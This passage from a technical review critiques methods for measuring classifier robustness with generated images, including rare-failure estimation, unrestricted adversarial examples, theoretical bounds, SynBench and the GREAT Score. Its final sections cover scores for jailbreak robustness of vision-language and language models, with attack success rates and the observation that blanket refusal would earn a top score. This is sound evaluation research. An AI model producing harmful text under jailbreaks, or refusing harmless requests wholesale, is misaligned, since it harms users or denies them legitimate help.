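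| Method | Images (with splitting) | Time | $t=10^{-5}$ | $t=10^{-10}$ | $t=10^{-15}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 25 (0) | 7,357 s | 96.7 (4.5) | none found | none found |
| Splitting only | 70 (70) | 7,262 s | 94.9 (2.7) | 87.6 (3.5) | 76.4 (4.7) |
| ACE, small run | 100 (20) | 2,173 s | 95.2 (2.4) | 86.7 (4.4) | 74.0 (6.7) |
| ACE, large run | 800 (60) | 6,878 s | 95.0 (0.4) | 86.4 (0.9) | 73.5 (2.8) |

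"None found" means plain sampling produced no counterexamples at those rates. Roughly a fifth of the images have failure rates between $10^{-15}$ and $10^{-5}$, and plain sampling would have missed most of them. The timings also explain why ACE gives steadier results. Splitting takes about 100 seconds per image, but increasing the number of images from 200 to 800 with the same amount of splitting added only about 0.7 seconds per extra image.

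Li, Zhao and colleagues treat smaller standard deviations as greater accuracy because they take all the methods to be unbiased. The table gives some reason to doubt that they are. At $t=10^{-15}$, the large ACE run averages 2.9 points below splitting alone, and the standard error of that difference would be about 1 point with 30 independent repeats of each. So the fitted line probably introduces a small bias at the most extreme rates, unless splitting itself is biased. The lack of a gradient attack matters much more than a few points of bias, because without one the results don't show how many of the images with failure rates below $10^{-15}$ an attacker could still break.

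### Misclassified images made from scratch

The methods so far search close to one starting image. An evaluator can also search all the images of a class that the generator can produce for ones the classifier gets wrong, with no starting image or norm bound. Researchers call these images unrestricted adversarial examples. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) uses a conditional GAN and searches for latent vectors whose images should show one class but which the classifier labels as another. It gives the example of a stop sign with a different font or size, which people would still recognise.

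The norm bound was useful, though, because it gave reason to believe that the attack had not changed an image's true label. Without it, people have to check the labels by looking at the images. Song and colleagues showed each image to five crowd workers, who chose a class or answered that none applied, and took the majority vote. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority vote matched the true label 99.6% of the time.

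They then generated 1,000 misclassified images per digit against each of two classifiers with certified defences. People assigned 86.6% of the images to the intended class for the first classifier and 88.8% for the second. For the digit 1, the figures were 48.3% and 57.3%. The second classifier was certified on 94.2% of the MNIST test set against $L_\infty$ perturbations of up to 0.1. The attack doesn't refute that certificate, because the generated images aren't small perturbations of test images.

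Of the generated images that fooled the classifier, people found 88.8% valid. This percentage reflects the search and the generator as much as the classifier, so it can't be subtracted from 100% to get robust accuracy. A classifier that fails only in a few rare cases could score the same as one that fails everywhere.

Kollovieh and colleagues replaced the GAN with a diffusion model. At each denoising step, gradients from the classifier steer the image towards a wrong prediction while the diffusion model still generates the requested class. Without steering, their CIFAR-10 classifier was about as accurate on the generated images as on real ones. Slight steering lowered its accuracy sharply with little change in FID, and strong steering visibly damaged the images.

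For the human check they recruited 60 people to label 200 images, 50 of each kind, and took the most common answer:

| Images | Classifier correct | People gave the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 98% | 100% |
| Generated, no steering | 94% | 94% |
| Real, modified to fool the classifier | 2% | 94% |
| Generated from scratch to fool the classifier | 0% | 70% |

With 50 images, the 70% could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%, but the drop from 94% is too large to be due to chance. Part of the drop comes from the same selection effect as in Riccio and Tonella's study, because Kollovieh and colleagues kept only the from-scratch images where the classifier disagreed with the label. Suppose 60 of 1,000 generated images have wrong labels, and the classifier is right about all of those and wrong about 2% of the rest. It then disagrees with the label on 79 images, and 60 of them are the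 generator's errors. Steering adds real failures, but it can also push an image into the other class.

Whether people can tell that an image is artificial matters less for measuring robustness than whether its label is correct, since a picture can look artificial and still clearly show a dog. In Song and colleagues' test, people shown a generated adversarial digit beside a real one picked out the generated one 77–78% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, argue that earlier human studies, including Song's, were too weak statistically to show whether people can spot artificial images. With 346 participants, they found that none of six recent attacks, three based on colour changes and three on diffusion models, produced imperceptible changes. They tested only modified images, not images generated from scratch.

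Most later work steers diffusion models. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes a family of such methods, including one designed to produce images that resemble naturally occurring mistakes. *ScoreAdv* (2025) works with or without a reference image. Black-box versions have mostly attacked a substitute model and relied on the attack transferring to the target. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead use the target classifier's output scores, and report better results than the transfer-based methods on ImageNet-type images. They also warn that steering towards the runner-up class can change what the image shows.

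In Song and colleagues' experiments, adversarial images made against one classifier often failed to fool others. They took adversarial digits made against one classifier, kept those whose labels people had confirmed, and gave them to five other classifiers. The original classifier got every digit wrong, but the others' accuracy ranged from 77.1% to 95.1%. An evaluator comparing 17 classifiers would therefore need new images and a new round of human labelling for each.

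## The best robustness a generated distribution allows

A robust accuracy of 60% at some perturbation size could be poor or close to the best possible. For natural images, nobody can tell which, because nobody knows their distribution. A generator's images come from a known process, usually Gaussian noise passed through a fixed function, and the mathematical properties of Gaussian noise are well understood. This makes it possible to calculate upper limits on robustness that apply to every classifier.

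### How regions grow in latent space

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, set out the argument for generators that don't take a class as input. It rests on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s. Take any region $A$ of latent space and expand it by adding every latent vector within a distance $t$ of it. Write $\Phi(x)$ for the probability that a standard normal number is below $x$. The expanded region $A_t$ then satisfies

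$$\Pr(A_t)\;\ge\;\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\Pr(A))+t\big).$$

Half-spaces, which contain everything on one side of a flat boundary, grow most slowly, and for them the bound is exact. A region that holds half of the probability grows to at least 84% at $t=1$ and 98% at $t=2$. These distances are short compared with the typical length of a latent vector, which is about 10 for a vector with 100 entries and about 100 for one with 10,000, and the minimum growth is the same in both cases.

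To get from latent vectors to images, the argument needs the generator's Lipschitz constant $L$, a number such that moving the latent vector by $t$ never changes the image by more than $Lt$. Suppose the classifier assigns no more than half of the images to any one class. Fawzi and colleagues prove that the share of images whose prediction changes under some perturbation of size $\eta$ or less is at least

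$$1-\sqrt{\pi/2}\;e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}.$$

At $\eta=2L$ this comes to 83%. If $L=1$ and the images are scaled to the same average length as the latent vectors, $2L$ is about a fifth of an image's length when the latent vectors have 100 entries and a fiftieth when they have 10,000. So every classifier is vulnerable to small perturbations of images from a smooth generator with many latent dimensions.

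They also bound global robustness, the average minimal perturbation. With ten equally common predicted classes, their formula gives a limit of about $0.47L$. Unusually for this kind of result, the limit extends to natural images if you add the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. This is the average distance you would have to move generated images to turn their distribution into the natural one. Nobody has a reliable value for it, and for a poor generator it could easily be larger than $0.47L$.

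The theorem also counts correct changes of prediction, which are unavoidable near a true class boundary. A generator that can turn a 3 gradually into an 8 will produce some images near that boundary. Fawzi and colleagues accept this and conclude that if human vision withstands small perturbations, natural images can't come from a smooth generator with very many latent dimensions.

The experiments used DCGAN, an early GAN with 100 latent entries. For CIFAR-10, the bound guarantees that at least a quarter of the images have an adversarial perturbation no longer than 10% of the image's length. For a network trained to resist attacks, the corresponding measured length was 0.2%, fifty times smaller. In latent space, where the bound doesn't depend on $L$, it was only four or five times larger than the measured value for the same network. Much of the looseness therefore comes from $L$, which describes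 the steepest change the generator can make and overstates most others.

### Bounds for conditional generators

A conditional generator is effectively a separate generator for each class, with no gradual path from a 3 to an 8. The argument about changing predictions then fails, because it needs the classes to be neighbours in latent space. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, expand the classifier's errors instead. Their version needs three definitions:

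- The risk of a classifier is the share of images it misclassifies.
- The adversarial risk at size $\varepsilon$ is the share of images that have a misclassified image within a distance $\varepsilon$, where "misclassified" refers to the true label of the altered image.
- Intrinsic robustness is one minus the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier can reach, among classifiers with a risk of at least some $\alpha$.

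The condition on $\alpha$ is essential, since a perfect classifier has no errors to expand and the argument puts no limit on it.

They also replace the Lipschitz constant with a local one. It only has to hold for steps of up to a radius $r$ in latent space, and it may fail for a small share $\gamma$ of latent vectors. For one class, the proof then goes as follows:

1. Collect the latent vectors whose images the classifier gets wrong. Together they have probability $\alpha$.
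2. Expand this region by $\varepsilon/L$. By the isoperimetric inequality, it now has a probability of at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)+\varepsilon/L)$.
3. Every vector in the expanded region lies within $\varepsilon/L$ of an error, so its image lies within $\varepsilon$ of a misclassified image, except for a share of at most $\gamma$.

If the classifier has a risk of at least $\alpha$ in every class, its robust accuracy is therefore at most

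$$1-\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)+\varepsilon/L\big)+\gamma ,$$

where $L$ is the largest of the classes' constants.

If the clean error is 5% and the perturbation size equals $L$, the expanded region has a probability of at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.05)+1)=\Phi(-0.645)\approx 0.26$, so robust accuracy can't exceed about 74% (ignoring $\gamma$). Zhang and colleagues put the limit at 75%. They state this limit for any classifier with an overall error of at least 5%, but it requires an error of at least 5% in each class. With ten equally common classes, a classifier with a 5% overall error could make all its errors in one class, getting half of that class wrong. The error region would then grow from 50% to 84% of that class, which is only 8.4% of all images, so the limit rises to about 92%.

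### When the altered image must also come from the generator

An ordinary adversarial perturbation usually produces an image that the generator would never make, such as a dog covered in faint, structured noise. The in-distribution adversarial risk leaves these images out. It is the share of images that are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a misclassified image that the generator can produce for the same class. It never exceeds the ordinary adversarial risk, because every image that counts towards it also counts towards the ordinary risk. The proof above uses only generated images, so its bound applies to both risks.

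The two risks have the same best achievable value. If we correct all of any classifier's mistakes on images that the generator can't produce, its errors on generated images stay the same, and so does its clean risk, but an attacker can no longer find errors outside the generator's range. The corrected classifier's ordinary adversarial risk therefore equals the original's in-distribution risk. Such a classifier exists, but building it would require knowing the true label of every possible image.

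Fawzi and colleagues give a more practical construction, which replaces each input with the nearest image the generator can make and then classifies that image. If the smallest in-distribution change that flips the original classifier's prediction has size $r$, the new classifier keeps its prediction under any change smaller than $r/2$. This guarantee depends on finding the nearest image exactly, which is a difficult optimisation problem.

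### Measured robustness against the bound

Zhang and colleagues tested their bound on ACGAN, a conditional GAN that they trained on MNIST, and on BigGAN, using ten ImageNet classes with the images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. To estimate $L$ for a class, they drew 1,000 latent vectors, tried 2,000 random steps of length up to 0.5 from each, and recorded each vector's largest ratio of image change to step length. They used the 99.9th percentile of these ratios as the estimate. Their estimates ranged from 7.8 to 11.0 for the digits and from 9.4 (bullfrog) to 14.9 (pickup truck) for the ImageNet classes.

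They trained classifiers on generated images with methods designed to make them resist attacks, then attacked them with PGD on 10,000 new generated images. Testing on generated images makes the comparison with the bound fair, but it doesn't show how the same classifiers would do on natural images. The lowest error without an attack was 1.7% on digits and 16.6% on the ImageNet classes, while the bounds assume errors of 1.5% and 15%.

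| Generated images | $L_2$ perturbation size | Upper bound on robust accuracy | Best trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.0 | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 97.8% | 83.5% |
| MNIST | 3.0 | 97.2% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 1.0 | 83.5% | 68.5% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 2.0 | 81.8% | 49.1% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 3.0 | 80.0% | 27.8% |

The bounds hardly differ from clean accuracy. For the ImageNet classes at size 1.0, the bound is slightly above the best clean accuracy, so it limits robustness no more than the clean errors already do. Even at 3.0, the growth of the error region accounts for only a few points of lost accuracy, while the best classifier loses more than 55. This argument therefore doesn't show that the classifiers' fragility is unavoidable.

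The true limits are probably higher than the bounds in the table, for two reasons. First, random steps seldom point in the steepest direction, so the estimates of $L$ are too low, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The effect is small, since doubling $L$ would raise the last bound in the table only from 80.0% to about 82.6%. Second, the published figures match the formula for classifiers that err at least 15% of the time in every class, but a classifier with an average error of about 15% will normally do better than that on some classes. If the errors can be divided among the classes in any way, the same inequality gives a bound of about 84%.

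The gap may be large because the classifiers are far from the best possible or because the bound is far too loose. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues searched for in-distribution adversarial images by adjusting the latent vector to reduce both the distance to the original image and the classifier's success. The classifiers withstood this attack much better than they withstood PGD, and their in-distribution robustness came close to the bound, especially for the ImageNet classes.

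Since the best in-distribution robustness equals intrinsic robustness, Zhang and colleagues conclude that today's classifiers are well short of the limit.

However, that conclusion depends on a thorough search, and they describe the search as hard to run well because it is sensitive to its starting point and can get stuck. If the search missed many adversarial images, the measured in-distribution robustness and the apparent limit are both too high.

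Zhang and colleagues go too far when they say their results imply that claims about inevitable adversarial examples do not apply to real image distributions. Their experiments cover only two generators' versions of digits and photographs, and a generator can leave out the rare and awkward images on which classifiers fail. A high upper bound on robustness also doesn't show that anyone can reach it.

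### SynBench

A simpler benchmark needs no trained generator. *SynBench* (Ko, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2022) proposed drawing the inputs directly from Gaussian distributions, one per class, for which the best classifier is known exactly. *What Would Gauss Say About Representations?* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2024) developed the method further. The inputs look like noise, and making them requires no real data, so they can't leak any.

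SynBench tests pretrained networks that turn an image into a list of features, called a representation, on which other people then train a simple classifier for their own task. In the basic version there are two equally common classes. Every pixel has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the class centres lie a distance $s$ on either side of a midpoint. The best classifier is a flat boundary halfway between them, with accuracy $a=\Phi(s)$. Write $\phi$ for the standard normal density. The average distance from a correctly classified input to the boundary is

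$$s+\frac{\phi(s)}{\Phi(s)} .$$

Ko and colleagues divide this distance by $s$ and plot the result against accuracy to get the reference curve. The scaled distance is 1.95 at 70% accuracy and 1.15 at 90%. The division by $s$ causes this drop, which they call a robustness-accuracy trade-off. The unscaled distance rises from 1.02 to 1.48, so the easier task also allows more robustness. A real trade-off appears when the noise is stronger in some directions than in others. The most robust boundary is then tilted away from the most accurate one, and has lower accuracy but longer distances.

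SynBench scores a network by feeding it inputs for many values of $s$, modeling the resulting features as Gaussian, and calculating the accuracy and scaled distance of the best robust linear classifier on those features. The score is the area under the network's curve above a chosen accuracy, divided by the area under the reference curve. A score near 1 means the network preserves nearly all of the separation between the classes.

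Across ten pretrained networks, the score's correlation with average accuracy on 27 real tasks was 0.79 with 2,048 synthetic noise images and above 0.9 with more than 30,000. Its correlation with robustness to the CW attack on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.74 to 0.84.

But the score uses distances between features, while an attacker changes pixels, and a tiny change to an image can move its features a long way. Ko and colleagues also attacked the synthetic inputs with PGD, and all ten networks had robust accuracy between 49.6% and 55.5%, when guessing would give 50%. The correlation between robust accuracy and the SynBench score, calculated from their published figures, is about −0.1. This doesn't refute the score, because with every network so close to guessing, the attack could hardly have separated more robust networks from less robust ones. The evidence linking the score to pixel-level robustness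 therefore comes from the real CIFAR-10 images.

The choice of Gaussian can also change the ranking of networks. With independent pixels, a medium-sized vision transformer (a common type of image network) scored 0.33 and a larger one 0.26. On real CIFAR-10 images, however, the larger network had the higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack, 57.0% against 32.1%. When Ko and colleagues made neighbouring pixels correlated, as they are in photographs, the two networks tied at 0.18 in the standard setting, and the larger one led in all four settings that require extra robustness.

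They made this change after seeing the wrong ranking, and justified it by showing that the new noise was statistically closer to three real datasets. An evaluator without real data could still assume that neighbouring pixels are correlated, as they are in almost any photograph or scan. But the evaluator couldn't measure how close the noise was to the images the network would eventually see, or check whether a better match would reverse the ranking again.

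## Scoring robustness from the confidence margin

An evaluator who can't run an attack can still see how confident the classifier is, and the GREAT Score uses nothing else. For an image $x$ that the generator made for class $y$, Li and colleagues define

$$g(x)=\sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\Big\{f_y(x)-\max_{k\neq y}f_k(x),\;0\Big\}.$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the classifier's confidence in class $k$, not the logit, so the braces contain the confidence margin, or zero if the classifier misclassifies the image. The constant $\sqrt{\pi/2}\approx1.253$ comes from the proof of the claimed guarantee and doesn't affect rankings.

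The algorithm repeats four steps for each image and then takes an average:

1. Generate an image of a randomly chosen class $y$.
2. Run the classifier on the image once and read off its confidence in every class.
3. Subtract the highest confidence in any other class from the confidence in $y$. If the result is negative, use zero.
4. Multiply by 1.253 and record the result.

The mean of the recorded values is the GREAT Score. Each image takes one forward pass and no gradients.

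Suppose a three-class classifier gives these confidences on four generated images:

| Image | Requested class | Bird | Dog | Ship | Margin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bird | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 1.053 |
| 2 | dog | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.376 |
| 3 | ship | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.188 |
| 4 | bird | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | −0.50 | 0 |

The scores add up to 1.617, so the GREAT Score is 0.404. Image 1 accounts for 65% of the total. If the classifier had got image 4 right with a margin of 0.04, its accuracy would have risen from 75% to 100%, but its GREAT Score only from 0.404 to 0.417. The score depends mostly on how confident the classifier is in its correct answers, so correcting a mistake adds little unless the new answer is also confident.

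The score runs from 0, for a classifier that is never right, to 1.253, for one that is always right with complete confidence. Some of the distances the score is meant to bound are larger than this maximum. For 12 of the 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers that Li and colleagues tested, the mean distortion found by the CW attack was above 1.253.

The margin affects robustness because an attacker must reduce it to zero to change the prediction. How large a perturbation this takes depends on how quickly the margin can shrink as the image changes. If a margin of 0.6 can shrink by at most 2 per unit of distance, no perturbation smaller than 0.3 will succeed, and if it can shrink by at most 1, the safe distance is 0.6. The GREAT Score measures only the margin and replaces this maximum rate with the same constant for every classifier.

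### The same logits, different scores

The choice between softmax and the sigmoid can change the score greatly. The next table shows the score of a correctly classified image under each function for three sets of logits, with the correct class's logit listed first.

| Logits | Softmax score | Sigmoid score |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 0 | 1.13 | 0.06 |
| 1.5, −1.5, −4.5 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| 1, 0, −1 | 0.53 | 0.29 |

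For the first set, softmax gives confidences of 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002, a margin of 0.903. The sigmoid gives 0.998, 0.953 and 0.500, a margin of only 0.045, because it pushes both leading classes close to 1. The same output therefore scores 20 times higher with softmax.

The second set is the first with 4.5 subtracted from every logit. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the softmax score stays the same, while the sigmoid score rises 14-fold. Subtracting 4.5 from every logit on every image would change neither the classifier's predictions nor the minimal perturbations. Classifiers are usually trained with a loss based on softmax, which this shift doesn't change either, so the overall level of the logits after training is partly arbitrary.

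The conversion can also reverse a ranking. Softmax puts the first set above the third, and the sigmoid does the opposite.

Li and colleagues used the sigmoid for CIFAR-10 and softmax for ImageNet. They say the sigmoid would make the score degenerate with 1,000 classes, but they don't explain why. The likely reason is that at least one of the 999 wrong classes will often have a logit high enough for a sigmoid close to 1, which makes the margin almost zero. The first row of the table shows that this can happen with three classes too. They give no reason for preferring the sigmoid on CIFAR-10.

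Scores on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 aren't comparable because they come from different conversions. The top ImageNet classifier scores 0.504 and the CIFAR-10 classifier that leads on RobustBench scores 0.507, but this doesn't mean that the two are similarly robust.

Comparing scores within CIFAR-10 also requires care. Two of the 17 classifiers have the same robust accuracy (86.4%) under AutoAttack on the generated images and similar mean distortions under the CW attack (1.332 and 1.253), but their GREAT Scores are 0.583 and 0.124. A difference in the level or spread of their logits could produce most of that gap even if the two were equally robust. Li and colleagues propose dividing the logits by a temperature before the conversion to correct such mismatches.

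An outside auditor may be unable to compute the sigmoid score, because it depends on the level of the logits as well as the differences between them. If a service returns only softmax confidences, the auditor can recover the differences by taking logarithms, but not the level.

### How many images are enough

Li and colleagues' second theorem limits the difference between the score on a finite set of images and the true average over everything the generator could produce. To be within $t$ of the true average with a failure probability of at most $d$, it asks for

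$$n\;\ge\;\frac{32e\,\ln(2/d)}{t^2}$$

images, where $e\approx2.718$. For 95% confidence, $d=0.05$ and $\ln 40\approx3.69$, so the numerator is about 321. An error of 0.1 then requires about 32,000 images. Turning the formula round, the 500 images that Li and colleagues use guarantee an error of at most $\sqrt{321/500}\approx0.80$. All of their CIFAR-10 scores lie between 0.112 and 0.583, so an error bar of 0.80 would cover the whole table from any point in it.

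The proof also omits the factor $\sqrt{\pi/2}$ "for simplicity", so it covers the mean margin, not the mean score. With the factor restored, the same argument requires about 50,000 images to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. With 500 images, it guarantees only an error of at most 1.00, when the maximum score is 1.253.

Fortunately, a much better bound was already in the textbooks. Hoeffding's inequality applies to any average of independent values that lie in a fixed range. For values between 0 and $\sqrt{\pi/2}$, it requires only

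$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\pi\,\ln(2/d)}{4\,t^2}.$$

| Bound, at 95% confidence | Images for an error of 0.1 | Error with 500 images |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' theorem | 32,100 | 0.80 |
| The same proof with the missing factor | 50,400 | 1.00 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 290 | 0.076 |

The theorem is true as stated, since Hoeffding's inequality proves it with about 110 times fewer images, but it understates the method's accuracy. With Hoeffding's inequality, the error bound for all 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers at once is about 0.10, which is enough to separate the five highest scores (0.507 and up) from the eight lowest (0.275 and down), but not to rank the top five.

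Even Hoeffding's inequality is cautious, because it allows for the possibility that every image scores either 0 or 1.253. For a classifier with a score near 0.5, that worst case has a standard error of about 0.027 at 500 images, which gives a 95% interval of roughly ±0.05. Real scores also fall between the extremes, so the real interval should be narrower. Comparisons between classifiers can be more precise still if all of them are tested on the same images, because an image that is easy for one classifier tends to be easy for the others, so part of the sampling error cancels. For these comparisons, it would be right to publish the standard error of each difference between two classifiers, which takes no extra computation. Li and colleagues publish neither these nor the standard errors of the individual scores in their CIFAR-10 results.

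They checked stability directly for one classifier by recomputing its score on sets of 50 to 10,000 generated images. They found the mean and its spread quite stable from about 500 images, as expected from the calculation above.

### Run time

Li and colleagues argue for the method largely on the basis of its speed. They report that it is around 800 to 2,000 times faster than AutoAttack on the same 500 generated CIFAR-10 images. The times per image in their own table give a lower range. Across the 17 classifiers, GREAT Score is about 450 to 1,800 times faster, with a median of about 860, and eight classifiers fall below 800. The published times are rounded to the nearest millisecond, but that is too small to explain the difference at either end of the range.

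Scoring is still much faster than AutoAttack after this correction. One image takes between 7 and 38 milliseconds, so scoring a classifier on 500 images takes 4 to 19 seconds. The published times for all 17 classifiers add up to just over two minutes, against about 47 hours for AutoAttack. The time grows in proportion to the number of images. In a separate test with a 50-layer network, 500 images took 3.3 seconds and 2,000 took 13.0 seconds. It is odd to stop at 500 images, since even the 32,000 that the theorem requires would take only 4 to 20 minutes per classifier.

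But the comparison leaves out several things:

- *The generator.* Li and colleagues exclude the cost of training it, which for the hospital's scans could be far higher than the cost of any attack.
- *Drawing the images.* They don't say whether the times include this. If they do, StyleGAN2 needs at most 7 milliseconds per image, the time of the fastest runs. A diffusion model would be much slower, although one set of images can serve for every classifier.
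- *Tuning the temperature.* Li and colleagues' calibrated scores, which agree better with RobustBench, require a 200-step CW attack on every generated image. A gradient step costs roughly as much as three forward passes, so this adds the equivalent of about 600 passes per image and uses up most of the saving, at least for the classifiers used in the tuning.

AutoAttack returns altered images that fool the classifier, which anyone can check, while the GREAT Score returns an average of confidence margins. Measuring ordinary accuracy on the same 500 images would also take one forward pass per image, so it would be just as fast as the GREAT Score. The GREAT Score's speed advantage over AutoAttack is therefore useful only if margins carry information about robustness that accuracy doesn't.

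### Scores for each class

A single average can hide a class that the classifier handles badly. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, split the GREAT Score by the images' labels and report a separate mean $\Omega_k$ for each class. If $n_k$ of the $n$ images belong to class $k$, the overall score is

$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Omega_k .$$

They call the decomposition exact and confirm that it holds with zero numerical error for 22 models. This check tests only their code, because splitting a sum into groups and adding the groups always returns the same sum.

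In the four-image example, the bird score is $(1.053+0)/2=0.526$, the dog score 0.376 and the ship score 0.188. From such a list, Shah and colleagues compute four summaries:

- The worst-class score is the lowest on the list, here 0.188.
- The range is the highest minus the lowest, here 0.338.
- The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, is the average difference between two classes drawn at random (the same one may come up twice), divided by twice the mean. It is 0 when all classes score the same, and here it is 0.21.
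- The penalised score is the unweighted mean of the class scores minus half the range, here $0.363-0.169=0.194$. The weight of one half is a choice.

A class average can hide weak images, just as the overall average hides weak classes. In the example, birds have the highest score even though the only misclassified image is a bird. A class average also doesn't show whether a low score comes from frequent mistakes or from narrow margins on correct answers.

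Shah and colleagues tested the same 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers and five ImageNet classifiers. Among the 17, "cat" had the lowest score in 13 and "dog" in the other four. "Automobile" had the highest score in ten, "horse" in five and "truck" in two. For the classifier with the widest range, the scores ran from 0.218 for cats to 0.652 for automobiles. Shah and colleagues suggest that the weakness on cats and dogs comes from the data, since the two look alike, and not from how a particular classifier was trained. The pattern fits that explanation, but the 17 results aren't independent evidence for it, because all the classifiers were trained to resist attacks on the same ten classes and were tested on shared data.

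These results probably come from real images. Shah and colleagues write that they use the standard test sets "with GAN-generated samples", which leaves the source unclear. But their overall scores are all within 0.010 of those Li and colleagues obtained on 500 real CIFAR-10 test images, and differ by up to 0.10 from the scores on generated images. Shah and colleagues also mention 1,000 images per class, as in the CIFAR-10 test set. If the images are real, an auditor without real data can't assume that generated images of cats would show the same weakness.

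Splitting the images by class also increases the sampling error. Shah and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality to all ten classes at once and get an error of at most 0.069 with 1,000 images per class. With Li and colleagues' 500 images, or about 50 per class, the bound would rise to 0.31, which is larger than most of the class scores. The bound for the range is twice the bound for a single class, so even with 1,000 images per class it is 0.14, larger than the smallest range in the study, 0.11. Images are easy to generate, so an auditor who wants class scores should generate many more.

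For the five ImageNet classifiers, the range between the highest and lowest class scores is 1.13 to 1.23, close to the maximum possible. Two of the classifiers have a worst-class score of 0.000, so each gets practically nothing right in at least one class. With 1,000 classes, though, the highest and lowest scores will be far apart for almost any classifier. The penalty makes all five scores negative, which suggests the range is a poor measure when there are this many classes.

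Shah and colleagues also report a tension between robustness and fairness, because classifiers with higher GREAT Scores tend to have wider ranges of class scores. That is at least partly a matter of scale. Doubling every class score would double the range, and a classifier with an overall score of 0.1 has little room for a wide range. The Gini coefficient removes this effect by dividing by the mean, and it tends to be lower for classifiers with higher GREAT Scores. The five CIFAR-10 classifiers with the highest GREAT Scores have the five lowest coefficients, from 0.105 to 0.142, and the other twelve have coefficients from 0.177 to 0.327. Across all 17, the rank correlation between the GREAT Score and the Gini coefficient, calculated from the published figures, is about −0.8. Higher-scoring classifiers therefore tend to have larger absolute gaps between classes but smaller relative ones, so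 whether there is a tension depends on which kind of gap an auditor cares about.

### Vision-language models

The method can be applied to any system, not just a classifier, given a generator of inputs and two numbers between 0 and 1, one for the right outcome and one for the wrong outcome. *Retention Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2024) applies it to vision-language models, which reply in text to an image and a text prompt. A jailbreak is an input that gets such a model to produce harmful text it was trained to refuse.

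A separate judge model rates each reply and returns a probability that it is toxic. The non-toxic probability minus the toxic one replaces the class margin:

$$\sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\{p_{\text{non-toxic}}-p_{\text{toxic}},\,0\}.$$

The two probabilities add up to 1, so a reply with a toxicity of 0.2 has a margin of 0.6 and a score of 0.75. The images no longer need labels, since a non-toxic reply is always the right outcome. The evaluation depends on the judge instead of the labels, so harmful text that the judge rates as non-toxic gets a high score.

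The score has two versions. Retention-I uses a diffusion model to generate images and averages the score over every combination of image and prompt. Retention-T keeps the image fixed and varies the prompt with a diffusion model that paraphrases text. Words have no natural distance between them, so Retention-T also uses a language model called BART to convert sentences into lists of numbers and back. It measures perturbations as distances between these lists, though a given distance has no obvious meaning in words.

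Li and colleagues tested three open models with about 13 billion parameters each and compared the scores with the success rates of existing jailbreak attacks. For Retention-I they used generated faces, 50 in each of four groups (young, old, women and men), with 50 prompts. For Retention-T they used 20 harmful requests, each paraphrased 50 times.

| Model | Retention-I | Image attack success | Retention-T | Text attack success |
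|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.577 | 42.5% | 0.207 | 46.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 0.513 | 50.0% | 0.164 | 84.5% |
| LLaVA | 0.243 | 58.4% | 0.342 | 9.4% |

In both cases, models with higher scores have lower attack success rates. A random order of three models would match one time in six, or one in 36 for both columns, so this is encouraging but weak evidence. Results for the four groups of faces are mixed. For InstructBLIP, ranking the groups by score gives the same order as ranking them by robustness to the attack. For LLaVA, the order is nearly reversed. Men's faces have the lowest score, 0.197, but also the lowest attack success rate, 52.2%.

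To test how adding vision affects robustness, Li and colleagues gave each vision-language model an image of random noise and compared its results with those of the text-only language model it was built on. Retention-T barely changed for MiniGPT-4 but fell by 0.087 for LLaVA and 0.166 for InstructBLIP. The text attack's success rate rose by 8.4 percentage points for LLaVA and 55.9 for InstructBLIP. Li and colleagues conclude that most vision-language models are less robust than the corresponding language models, based on declines in two of the three models.

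Li and colleagues also scored two commercial systems from 2023, GPT-4V and Google's Gemini Pro Vision, through their public interfaces. Gemini let users choose how much harmful content to block. Its Retention-I score was 0.247 with no blocking and 1.193, 1.238 and 1.245 at the three blocking settings, from loosest to strictest. GPT-4V scored 1.206, which falls between Gemini's scores at the two looser blocking settings, although the paper's discussion places it between the two strictest.

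The increase from 0.247 to 1.193 mainly shows that the filter works, because Li and colleagues counted every blocked request as having zero toxicity. A system that blocked all requests, including harmless ones, would get the maximum score of 1.253. A classifier can't get the maximum GREAT Score by giving every image the same answer, because it would be wrong about most of them.

The speed advantage shrinks to between 2 and 30 times because each score now requires a whole written reply and a judge's verdict on it. Both take much longer than one pass through an image classifier.

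### Language models

*GRE Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2026, Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics) extends the approach to text-only models. It uses a conditional generator to produce synthetic text and replaces the class margin with a margin in refusal scores. Li, Chen and Ho tested eight language models on five dimensions covering ethics, safety and potential misuse.

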